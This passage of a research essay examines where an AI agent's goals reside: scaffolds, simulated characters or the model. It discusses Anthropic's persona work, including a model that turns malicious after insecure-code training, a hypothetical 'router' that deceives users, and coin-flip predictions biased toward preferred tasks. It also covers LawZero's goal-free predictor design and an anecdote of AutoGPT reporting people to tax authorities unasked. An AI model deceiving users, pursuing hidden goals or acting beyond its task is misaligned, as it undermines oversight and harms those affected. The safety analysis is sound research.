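Conditioning on winning and retraining both helped, but the direct measure of incoherence did not fall steadily. For games in which the model went first, it was 4.48 before retraining, 4.05 after one round and 4.63 after two. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts a decline only in the limit, but it means the experiment doesn't confirm that reduced incoherence caused the better scores. The scores may have improved because the model had more practice against random opponents.

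Douglas and colleagues also suggest leaving the two failures in place to limit what a simulated agent can do. The choice is harder for a developer who wants both a capable agent and a model without goals. Selecting winning games and training the model on them rewards it for results, which LawZero rules out when training its predictor.

### What training for action costs in prediction

If training a model to act also made it worse at prediction, there would be a practical reason to keep the two jobs separate. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, looked for this effect in models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of turning a base model into an assistant. They compared models from two open families, Llama 2 and OLMo, before and after this training, using *perplexity*, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the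 words that come next.

The assistants predicted worse than their base models on all nine collections of text, which included encyclopaedia articles, news and scientific papers. They did worse even on conversations with chat assistants, the kind of text closest to their later training. Li and colleagues then trained every model further on the same sort of text as the test. The assistants still predicted worse than the base models, which suggests that their training as assistants had changed more than their style.

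When continuing its own text, an assistant also gave the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for a base model. Li and colleagues collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common run of ten tokens appeared in 60 per cent of an assistant's answers to the same prompt. They call the longer repeated passages *anchor spans* and think these guide a long answer like an outline.

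On this basis, Li and colleagues argue that acting and predicting text conflict fundamentally in a model of fixed size. An agent has to make its own later steps predictable to carry out a long plan, while a good model of text has to preserve all the variety in what people might write next. They propose combining two models, one to predict and one to act. The scaffolds that score consequences with a separate predictor are a version of this idea.

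The experiments support a narrower conclusion because they cover only versions of Llama 2 and OLMo, one family of training methods and a single training run of each model. They also measure how well the models predict text, and a model could get worse at predicting an author's next word without getting worse at forecasting whether a patch will interrupt a server. A later study, *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026), addresses the reverse question in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. At 710 points in the simulation, it measures how much more probability a model assigns to the true next observation than to a false one, and compares this with how the model distributes probability across actions.

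### One model in several scaffolds

Early language agents relied almost entirely on prompting. AutoGPT, released in 2023, put GPT-4 in a loop that asked it to divide a goal into steps, carry them out and review the results. Such agents often repeated themselves or lost track of the goal. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute, the best models in late 2023 completed under 5 per cent of software tasks that would take a person an hour, and the best models two years later completed over 40 per cent.

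Current agents score close to the maximum on some of the benchmarks that developers used to track this progress. In SWE-bench and its successors, each task is a real problem from an open-source software project, and an agent solves it if its code changes pass hidden tests. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired or removed 480 faulty tasks from one of these benchmarks. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code, solved 99.4 per cent of the 642 tasks that remain.

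Dan and colleagues also ran three models with downloadable weights in each of three scaffolds. One scaffold, mini-swe-agent, gives the model a single tool for running commands. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files.

| Tasks solved | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
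| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The choice of scaffold changed the two stronger models' scores by less than two points and Inkling's by 7.5. Scores this close to 100 per cent leave little room for differences, but the pattern was the same on the 51 hardest tasks. Inkling solved between 21 and 32 of them depending on the scaffold, while GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44. Changing the model within mini-swe-agent made a larger difference on those tasks, with scores ranging from 52.9 per cent for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 88.2 per cent for Kimi K3.

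Agents often get different results when they repeat the same task with nothing changed, so part of any gap between scaffolds may be chance. Liu and Han (*What Does a Harness Buy?*, 2026) measured this variation by running seven models in three scaffolds and repeating many of the runs. The table shows results for four of the models on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the benchmark. Each number comes from a single run.

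| Tasks solved out of 45 | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21, 23 | 22 | 19 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 15, 13 | 11, 11 |

A typical change of scaffold changed whether the system solved the task on 13 per cent of the tasks. Running the same system again also changed the result on 13 per cent, and changing the model did so on 26 per cent. No scaffold was consistently best. On a larger set of easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models.

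Liu and Han did find larger effects in particular pairings of scaffold and model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode's success rate on the easier tasks was 8 to 9 points lower than the other scaffolds'. This is probably because OpenCode doesn't ask the model to continue when a reply reaches the length limit. Of its attempts, 34 ended with a reply that was cut off, and 33 of those failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the easier ones.

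Extra scaffold features can make an agent worse. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested agents on 58 chains of requests, where each request builds on the software left by earlier ones. It ran four models in mini-swe-agent and in three scaffolds with more features. The fuller scaffold did clearly worse than mini-swe-agent in five of the twelve comparisons and clearly better in none.

Scaffolds seem to have mattered more for older models. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 23.2 per cent with the SWE-agent scaffold and 38.8 per cent with the Agentless scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested the same model on simulated customer service for a shop, and its average score ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 across four scaffolds. But the experiment used only 15 tasks per combination, and the noise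 in a single run was about 0.13, so the range probably overstates the effect.

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, used public leaderboards to estimate how much the model and the scaffold each contribute to an agent's ability, with a statistical method that psychologists developed to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of a test. Across 35 runs of SWE-bench Verified in which models and scaffolds overlapped enough to compare, the model accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 14 per cent and the pairing of the two for 5 per cent. The sample is small, and the plausible range for the scaffold's share is 2 to 39 per cent. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks in a computer terminal, the model accounted for 88 per cent, the scaffold for 8 per cent and the pairing for 4 per cent. The range for the scaffold's share there was much narrower, at 4 to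 14 per cent.

These percentages compare working scaffolds, so they don't measure how much a model needs a scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same scaffold scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4 per cent with a complete one. Once they have a basic working loop, though, recent models gain little from more elaborate software on these tasks.

The scaffold's token budget may matter more than its design. AISI found that a simple scaffold and a cap of 2.5 million tokens understated what recent models could do. When AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens in a simulated attack on a computer network, it judged that a larger budget would probably improve performance further. Newer models also gained more from larger budgets, so stopping early understates a strong model's ability more than a weak one's. Scaffolds can also differ greatly in price for the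 same result. Liu and Han found that running GLM-5.3-Flash in Claude Code cost three to four times as much per attempt as running it in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in tasks solved.

The evidence is much weaker for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CUA-Lite* (2026) ranks GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 highest on such tasks, but it runs each model in a different scaffold, so its rankings can't separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

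### How much came from training models to act

A minimal scaffold now gets almost the same results as an elaborate one, so most of the progress since 2023 must have come from the models. Over the same period, developers have trained the models on more text, made them larger and trained them to use tools, and all of these changes count as the model's contribution on a leaderboard.

The clearest evidence on training models to act comes from *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026), which compares open models before and after other developers fine-tuned them on records of agents repairing software. For the two pairs below, those records came from a scaffold called OpenHands. The scores are percentages of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved.

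| | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| The same after agent training (SWE-Lego) | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| The same after agent training (Nebius) | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

In OpenHands, the training raised each model's score by about 24 points, nearly doubling it. Much of the gain carried over to Claude Code, but not all of it was general skill. The Nebius model scored 29 points lower in mini-swe-agent than in OpenHands. The SWE-Lego model did worse in OpenCode after training than before, because it wrote tool requests in a format that OpenCode couldn't read.

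Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that a model trained on one scaffold's records learns that scaffold's patterns, particularly its way of planning. They point out that scores vary less between scaffolds before agent training. That is true in percentage points, but Qwen3-32B already scored more than three times as high in OpenHands as in mini-swe-agent before that training, so for models of this size the choice of scaffold can matter as much as the training. Asking two of the trained models to write a plan before starting added only about two points.

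If these results carry over to the largest models, training to act accounts for a substantial part of the gain since 2023. The exact share is unknown, because the frontier models also improved in other ways and their developers trained them with rewards as well as examples. The starting scores of 29.0 and 25.2 don't show what a pure predictor could do, since both Qwen models had already been through post-training. We still lack a comparison with a current base model, trained only on text, in a good modern scaffold.

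## Whether the goals lie in the scaffold, the simulated character or the model

On recent coding benchmarks, most of an agent's ability comes from its model, but its goal could come from somewhere else. Suppose the administrator of the web server types "close the flaw tonight" and the agent starts patching. The goal might be that sentence, which the scaffold stores and anyone can edit. The goal might instead belong to a character, the diligent assistant whose words the model is predicting. Or training might have given the model goals that happen to agree with the sentence for now. One way to tell these apart is to replace the sentence with "avoid any interruption tonight" and see how much of the old behaviour persists.

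### A goal that anyone can read

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) argue that *language agents* are safer than other agents because their goals are written down. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town in which each resident is a program with a file of observations, goals and plans in English. The program repeatedly queries a language model for what the resident should do. One resident, Sam Moore, began a day with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking people for their votes.

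In Smallville, as in Codex, the program mainly puts sentences from the agent's files into a prompt, and whether they then govern the agent's next action depends on the model. The argument instead assumes that these sentences are the agent's goals because the program fixes what they do.

The next premise is that stating a goal in words avoids the errors that come from expressing it as a reward. Researchers once wanted a learning system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the brick over. A language agent told in English to stack the bricks would not do this, because its model has learned what stacking means. That is an advantage, but the model learned this through training, much of which may have used rewards, so a badly chosen reward can still affect how the model treats the goal. A goal stated in words can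 also be incomplete. The forum essay *Scaffolded LLMs* repeats a claim by Dan Neidle that AutoGPT, asked only to find people advertising tax avoidance schemes, tried to report them to the UK tax authority.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also expect written goals to carry over to new situations. In one experiment, a system learned to open chests in a place with many chests and few keys. When it was moved to a place with many keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need. A language agent can work out that a spare key is useless. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also describe a similar failure in a language model. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to give helpful answers to harmless questions, and it then also explained how to steal without getting caught.

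A further premise is that people, or a weaker AI system, can read the agent's plans and stop the dangerous ones. *Scaffolded LLMs* objects that a sentence may mean something different to the model than to a reader. For example, some strings of characters, known as glitch tokens, made older GPT-3 models behave bizarrely for no reason visible in the text. The essay also points out that the agent can easily find and rewrite a goal stored in a separate, labelled file.

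The last premise is that the model has no hidden goals to pursue through the agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that nobody tells the model its answers are driving an agent, so it has no reason to mislead and no way to identify which answers would serve such goals. The first claim is no longer true, since Codex's prompt describes the agent's tools and permissions, and developers now train models on records of agents at work. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also argue that the model's parameters don't change while the agent runs, so a long-term scheme would need notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them. This argument still holds to some extent, but only if people can understand the notes.

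To show what is at stake, they start from Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the risk that humans lose control of advanced AI. He multiplied four probabilities: that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones (40 per cent), that some systems then seek power (65 per cent), that this goes far enough to disempower humanity permanently (40 per cent), and that this would be an existential catastrophe (95 per cent). This gives about 10 per cent. If language agents cut the first and third probabilities by 90 per cent and the second by half, the risk falls to 0.05 per cent. If they cut the first and third by only half and the second by a quarter, it falls to 1.9 per cent.

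The reduction in the third figure is the hardest to defend. It applies only when systems are already seeking power, which means written goals have failed to prevent it. An agent's written plans are least likely to reliably predict what it will do in those cases.

### A goal that belongs to a character

A model can also produce goal-directed behaviour by predicting somebody who has a goal. *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic (2026), develops this idea, often called the simulator account, and credits it to earlier writers, including janus (2022) and Shanahan and colleagues (2023). In one of the paper's examples, the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a story in which Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. David gives her a lukewarm reference. To predict this, the model has to represent an ambition that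 belongs to David rather than to the model itself.

According to Marks and colleagues, post-training then refines one such character, which they call the Assistant, and its traits largely determine how the finished product behaves. Their best evidence comes from experiments with insecure code. When researchers trained a model to write such code in answer to ordinary programming requests, it also began to express a desire to harm people. This didn't happen when they used the same code but changed the requests to ask for insecure code. The change in requests altered what the code implied about its writer, since a programmer who secretly adds security holes is probably malicious and one who adds them on request probably isn't.

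Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity inside the network that control such character traits. Marks and colleagues report that prompts and further training act on the same patterns. If so, the scaffold and the character are not fully separate, because the text that gives an agent its task can also change the character that carries it out. Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may make their account look stronger than it is, since the patterns a model reuses from its initial training may be the easiest for researchers to interpret.

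The account leaves open whether the network has goals apart from those of its characters. Marks and colleagues use the term "operating system view" for the position that it has none and is like a simulation in which the Assistant lives. At the other extreme, the network is a "shoggoth", named after a fictional monster, which has alien goals and plays the Assistant only as long as that serves them.

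Marks and colleagues describe an intermediate possibility, which they call the router. Suppose a model can predict Alice, whose knowledge ends in 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers then train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to predict a version of Alice who lies, or it could learn to act as a router, switching to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be telling the truth, but the system as a whole would be deceiving its users, and nobody could discover this by studying either character. Marks and colleagues also consider a story-like tendency, in which the model predicts a helpful assistant who becomes corrupt later in the story without having planned to.

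Marks and colleagues expect training to build on existing characters, because adapting one is easier than learning to pursue goals from scratch. But reinforcement learning has produced superhuman chess and Go players from networks that started with random weights and had no human games to imitate, so goals can arise without characters. Much more post-training would give such goals more opportunity to arise. Marks and colleagues did not find that their account became a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they describe this as an intuitive judgement.

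### Outputs selected to cause an outcome

In the online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a commenter called Raymond D argued that almost any system looks harmless under some description. A classifier that rates chess moves becomes a chess player once somebody plays its top-rated moves, and even a language model that runs an agent is "merely" predicting the next token. Raymond D also expected a powerful predictor to form hypotheses about itself, and thought that errors in its picture of the world could have the same effect as lasting goals.

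The main reply came from mattmacdermott, whose handle matches the name of Matt MacDermott, an author of two of the formal papers discussed below. mattmacdermott placed training methods on a scale. At one end is a system trained on a company's share price, taking many actions a second over several years. Reinforcement learning for current language models is some way down the scale, because the tasks are shorter and less closely tied to the outside world. At the other end, training scores each output directly and ignores its later effects. mattmacdermott argued that a competent system trained on the share price is almost certain to be a powerful agent, and that one trained by scoring each output directly could become an agent by accident but is much less likely to.

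Another commenter then claimed that a predictor becomes an agent as soon as anyone acts on its advice. mattmacdermott proposed in reply that a worrying agent is one whose outputs are *selected to cause an outcome*, and so depend on how people will respond to them. For example, an adviser who wants the web server patched, and knows that the administrator always does the opposite of what they are told, will recommend leaving the server alone. A truthful forecaster that estimates a 92 per cent chance that patching closes the flaw will report that figure however the administrator uses it.

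Under this criterion, where the goal lies in a chess system depends on how its move classifier was trained. Suppose the classifier learned from records of finished games to estimate each move's chance of winning. Given the same ratings, a program that plays the highest-rated move will try to win and one that plays the lowest-rated move will try to lose, so the goal is in the program. Now suppose that training instead rewards the classifier whenever the program using it wins. If that program plays the lowest-rated move, the classifier would learn to give the best moves the lowest ratings. It would then be using the ratings to choose moves, so the goal would be in the classifier.

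Raymond D's example therefore shows that examining a model is not enough to predict what a system built on it will do, but not that the model is steering. The reply shows a real difference between a truthful oracle and an agent, but mattmacdermott explicitly assumed that developers had succeeded in building the oracle and set aside self-fulfilling predictions. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that an oracle that doesn't account for the effects of its own predictions is unlikely to arise by default.

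The two commenters agreed more about scaffolds. Raymond D thought it was easy to turn an oracle into an agent by accident whenever its answers have a consistent effect on the world. According to mattmacdermott, a scaffold with a feedback loop could in principle produce dangerous agency as easily as training on long-term outcomes, although asking an oracle for a single plan was much less worrying. A third participant added that if training without using outcomes needs more computation to reach the same ability, the extra computation might bring back some agency.

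Training on outcomes is also weaker evidence of a goal than it may seem. *Optimisation*, a forum essay, distinguishes systems that predict and plan from systems shaped by selection. Selection can produce a system that reliably reaches an outcome without intending to, and that fails when conditions change. For example, a coding agent may have learned habits that usually produce code that passes the tests, without representing "pass the tests" as an aim.

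### Definitions that can be tested

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, turn a similar idea into a formal test. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three icy squares. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The chance of getting the cheese is then

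choose right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

choose left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

If an experimenter changes the 0.9 to 0.1, the two results swap. A mouse that learns of the change and starts going left is an agent, but a rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not, because the rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

A thermostat also fails the test. If somebody makes the heater cool the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Kenton and colleagues say that, similarly, the training process is an agent for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, but the finished policy generally isn't, because it is frozen. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever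 created them, which supports mattmacdermott's emphasis on training.

Language models complicate this because their behaviour can adapt while their parameters stay frozen. If an administrator tells a capable agent that the "restart" command now shuts the server down for good, the agent will stop using it. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because people adapt when someone tells them about such changes in ordinary language. By the same reasoning, a frozen model in a scaffold can count as an agent.

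To find out whether the predictor is using its forecasts to steer the outcome, the experimenter also has to change what the program does with them, as when the owner replaces "lower" with "higher". If a plumber instead reverses the greenhouse valve and the predictor learns of it, its forecasts will change, but only because the valve's effect has.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a number. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may credit a system with goals to the extent that doing so helps us predict it. Their measure compares two predictions of a system's behaviour. One assumes that it chooses at random, and the other assumes that it pursues a given goal with whatever level of competence fits best. If a mouse that can see the cheese goes towards it 80 per cent of the time, the measure, using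 natural logarithms, is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

The result depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher considers. Any system that always gives the same output in the same situation can get the maximum score when the outcome is its own text, so the measure reveals little about a language model unless it is applied to effects such as the state of a server. MacDermott and colleagues add that the goal of a system that follows instructions has to include the instruction. Suppose an administrator tells an agent on half of all nights to patch the server and on the other nights to leave it alone. The measure gives these results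 for three possible agents.

| What the agent does | Directed at having the server patched | Directed at doing as instructed |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the instruction | 0 | 0.69 |
| Patches when told to, and on one in five of the other nights | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Patches every night | 0.69 | 0 |

An agent with a leftover preference for patching scores only 0.02 on the goal it shouldn't have, so a weak preference is easy to miss. The measure also covers only situations that have come up, and an agent that followed every instruction for a year might still behave differently when the stakes change. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that experiments like those of Kenton and colleagues could separate true goals from ones that only fit past behaviour.

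Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask something else: how much of its ability does a model use on the goal it has received? Their measure is

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and can measure them as often as it likes with an unreliable ruler. Two blocks chosen at random have an average combined height of 15 centimetres. Suppose a model could average 17 if it measured as well as it does when measuring is its only job, but it averages 16.5. It has gained 1.5 of a possible 2 centimetres over random choice, so it scores 0.75. The researchers estimated what a model could achieve by testing each skill separately and simulating the combination.

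Most of the eight models tested scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements. Prompts meant to motivate them helped only moderately. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. But the result counts against the goal lying entirely in the scaffold, because the goal was stated plainly in the prompt and how hard a model worked on it still depended largely on the model. A low score can't show that a model has a rival goal, because an agent that quietly works against its instructions could score the same as one that doesn't try very hard.

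### Replacing the written goal

When a scaffold uses a neutral predictor to score consequences, the goal lies entirely in the scaffold, so replacing it removes the old goal completely. In the web server example, a new goal changed the action but none of the predictor's figures.

Giving an agent built on a trained assistant a new written goal also changes its task, but other preferences may remain. If these belong to the Assistant character rather than the network, they should disappear when the model predicts somebody else's words. Marks and colleagues ran a relevant test with no written goal. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a human user, who says that a coin flip will decide which of two tasks the assistant must do. Heads means working out the odds of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means planning to poison a city's water supply. The message stops just before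 the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent.

Marks and colleagues repeated this with 50 combinations of tasks the model tends to prefer or avoid, swapping which task went with heads. The model still favoured whichever result led to the preferred task. The base model usually gave each result about even odds, as a truthful predictor of a fair coin should. Post-training had therefore made the model's predictions depend on what they would lead to, even in lines the Assistant doesn't speak.

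The effect seems limited to certain subjects. When Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a data file, much as a base model might. But Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when continuing a document with instructions for making anthrax.

These results rule out the view that such an agent's preferences are all in its scaffold and its model is still a pure predictor. They don't show whether the preferences belong to the character or the network. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into everything the model writes, that the network may have taken on the same preferences itself, or that it may have learned to predict stories in which things go the Assistant's way. A stronger test would give the same network a character with opposite preferences and check which preferences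 its coin predictions favoured. The coin test also involves a single word, so it shows a bias in prediction but not that the model would plan or act over many steps to get what it prefers.

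## Whether a predictor can be trained to have no goals of its own

In the coin test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a fair coin would land on the side that led to the task it tended to prefer. A predictor with that bias would mislead any scaffold that relied on its probabilities. Bengio and colleagues describe how they would train a predictor without this bias to serve as the core of LawZero's Scientist AI. To avoid implicit agency, their design changes how the training data present human writing and never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers.

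### "Someone said X" and "X is true"

A language model learns from a web page by predicting its words, whether or not they are true. Bengio and colleagues would first convert every source into true statements, a step they call *contextualisation*. Direct measurements, the results of running code and proved theorems enter the dataset as facts. Almost everything else enters as a *communication act*, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time and place. For example, a Flat Earth Society page becomes the statement that the page claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, which is true even though the claim is false. In the conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) put even the claims in scientific papers in this category.

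Most of what people want to know never appears in such a dataset as a fact, so the predictor has to infer it. A component called the Explainer suggests relevant statements. Whenever a source claims X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible explanations. The predictor gives that statement a probability, and training adjusts the probability according to how well the statement explains the records.

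Suppose the vendor of the web server's software announces that a patch closes the flaw. Before the announcement, the predictor put the chance that the patch works at 60 per cent. It has learned that this vendor announces success for 95 per cent of patches that work and 50 per cent of those that don't. The probability of the announcement is then different from the probability that it is true:

P(the vendor says the patch works) = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

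P(the patch works | the vendor says so) = 0.6 × 0.95 / 0.77 = 0.74

A model that imitates the vendor learns only the 0.77. The Scientist AI predictor should be able to give either number, depending on how the query is worded. Suppose an independent tester reports success for 80 per cent of working patches and 10 per cent of faulty ones. If this tester also reports success, the probability that the patch works rises to 0.96.

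All of this depends on "X is true" keeping its ordinary meaning inside the network. Thousands of web pages repeat the myth that people use only ten per cent of their brains. If "X is true" meant "people commonly say X" inside the network, it would predict those pages very well. Bengio and colleagues expect the ordinary meaning to prevail because a single fact can explain measurements, quotations and translations in many different contexts. They present this as an assumption and suggest ways to test it, such as giving the predictor the same claim in both forms and checking whether its answers stay consistent when the claim is reworded. When an audience member asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio said that these meanings might drift. The paper also states what the conversion step must achieve but gives no complete algorithm for it.

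### The target of training

The 0.96 above is a *posterior*, a probability that combines initial assumptions, called the *prior*, with the evidence. Training aims at the posterior for every query at once:

P_n(*y* | *x*) = P_0(*y* | *x*, D_n)

Here *y* is the statement in question, *x* is its context, D_n is the dataset of *n* records and P_0 is the prior. The prior covers an enormous range of causal models, each a program that describes what causes what, and gives more weight to shorter programs. Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly, so training would instead reduce a score, J, that is zero only when the predictor matches the posterior on every query.

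Bengio and colleagues call a predictor *honest* if it approximates the posterior, so an honest predictor can still be wrong when data are scarce or the prior is poor. They show that with enough computation, the predictor will almost never be confident where the posterior is not. But this follows almost directly from their assumption that training converges to the posterior on the queries people will make, and they don't estimate how much computation is enough. Bengio describes the guarantee as one-sided, meaning that the predictor may answer "unknown" to something it could have worked out, but people can rely on its confident answers.

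That guarantee covers statements that are definitely true or false, so it doesn't cover a prediction that an outage will happen next week. Bengio's solution is to ask about the posterior instead. The statement "the probability of an outage is between 0.90 and 0.95" is definitely true or false once the prior and the dataset are fixed, even though the outage remains uncertain.

### Steering with accurate forecasts

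An accurate predictor can still have a goal if its forecasts influence events. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to predict the result. One way to be right is to predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly.

Bengio and colleagues respond with *consequence-invariance*. In its plain form, no part of training may reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what its released answers cause. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results, and choosing between saved versions of the model by measuring their errors after release. The predictor may still learn to answer questions about consequences. If someone asks whether publishing a forecast would move a share price, training can penalise the predictor for disagreeing with the posterior, but not for moving the price. Bengio would also exclude anticipated effects, so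 that the predictor gains nothing in training from a bias that it expects to make its later forecasts easier.

The paper also defines the property mathematically and illustrates it with a random walk. A counter starts at zero on a number line and moves one step left or right each turn. The predictor announces the probability of a step to the right. Any announcement from 25 to 75 per cent sets the actual probability to that value, so every forecast in this range is accurate. A predictor with the goal of getting the counter to +5 could announce 75 per cent whenever the counter was below 5 and 25 per cent whenever it was above, and its forecasts would always be accurate.

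To exclude this, Bengio and colleagues consider swapping left and right throughout the future. Nothing known before release favours either side, so the swapped future is exactly as probable as the original, and a consequence-invariant predictor must treat the two alike. If it announces a 60 per cent chance of a step to the right at +3, it must announce a 60 per cent chance of a step to the left at −3, and 50 per cent for each at zero. The predictor whose goal is to have the counter at +5 fails because it announces a 75 per cent chance of a step to the right at +3, at −3 and at zero.

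This property is weaker than having no goal. As Bengio and colleagues point out, a predictor that always pulls the counter back to zero has this property, because zero is its own mirror image. So does a predictor that always pushes the counter further from zero in whichever direction it has already gone. The property only prevents a predictor from favouring one of two futures that the prior and the known past make equally likely. Few important outcomes have such a counterpart. For example, no simple swap turns a future in which the web server stays secure into one in which somebody breaks into it, because the two differ in thousands of ways. Bengio and colleagues say that the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist and can be expressed as queries, which they do not analyse.

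They prove that the posterior itself is consequence-invariant. It is calculated from the prior and the past records, and the swap changes neither. A partly trained predictor will usually break the symmetry through ordinary errors, so they apply the requirement to the training process, which must treat a predictor and its mirror image alike at every update. They admit that this requirement is strong and hard to check from a model's behaviour. They also argue that rewarding consequences would violate it, but have not worked out the exact relation between the mathematical property and the plain rule.

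### Forecasts that change what they predict

Self-fulfilling forecasts also raise the question of what an honest predictor should announce. Suppose depositors stay calm if the published chance of a run on their bank is below 50 per cent, and the true chance is then 5 per cent. If the published figure is 50 per cent or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the true chance is 90 per cent. A forecast *q* is consistent with its own effects if

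*q* = P(run | do(publish *q*))

Both 5 and 90 per cent satisfy this equation, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one to the other, but the choice between them largely decides whether the bank survives.

Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the scaffold. The predictor estimates what would follow from each possible announcement, and a written rule that people can inspect selects one, for example the one least likely to lead to harm. In this case the scaffold would publish 5 per cent. The system as a whole then influences the outcome through the rule, but training has not given the predictor a goal concerning it.

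Some forecasts defeat themselves. Suppose a warning of overload keeps visitors away from a web server. If the published chance of overload is below 50 per cent, people visit as usual and the true chance is 90 per cent. If it is 50 per cent or more, they stay away and the true chance is 5 per cent, so no published figure can be correct. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the scaffold can release the forecast with roughly the smallest error. In whole percentages that is 49, which is wrong by 41 points, while 50 is wrong by 45. But publishing 49 per cent makes an overload very likely and publishing 50 per cent almost prevents it, so the rule needs to consider harm as well as error.

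### The bound on dangerous predictors

If training reached the posterior exactly, the predictor would have no hidden goals. Real training only approximates the posterior, and some of the imperfect predictors it might produce could cause serious harm. The paper's main theorem bounds the probability that training produces one of these dangerous predictors.

The developer first names a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor is *dangerous* if using it, with a guardrail that withholds answers it classifies as too harmful, would raise the odds of that event by more than a chosen factor compared with never answering. This increase is calculated using the posterior, so if the dataset contains no evidence of a hazard, a predictor that misses it will not count as dangerous.

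Bengio and colleagues then sort all possible predictors into narrow *loss bands*, so that those in the same band have almost the same score J. Two quantities follow:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are random.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that fraction within a band.

The table gives an invented example with three bands, at a single moment in training.

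| Band | Dangerous before training | Dangerous after training | Share of training runs in this band |
|---|---|---|---|
| High loss | 2 per million | 4 per million | 10% |
| Medium loss | 1 per million | 5 per million | 30% |
| Low loss | 0.5 per million | 5 per million | 60% |

R_shell is 2 per million, from the high-loss band, and C_bad is 10, from the low-loss band. The theorem states that

P(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

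which here is 20 per million. The true figure is the average of the third column weighted by the fourth, or 4.9 per million.

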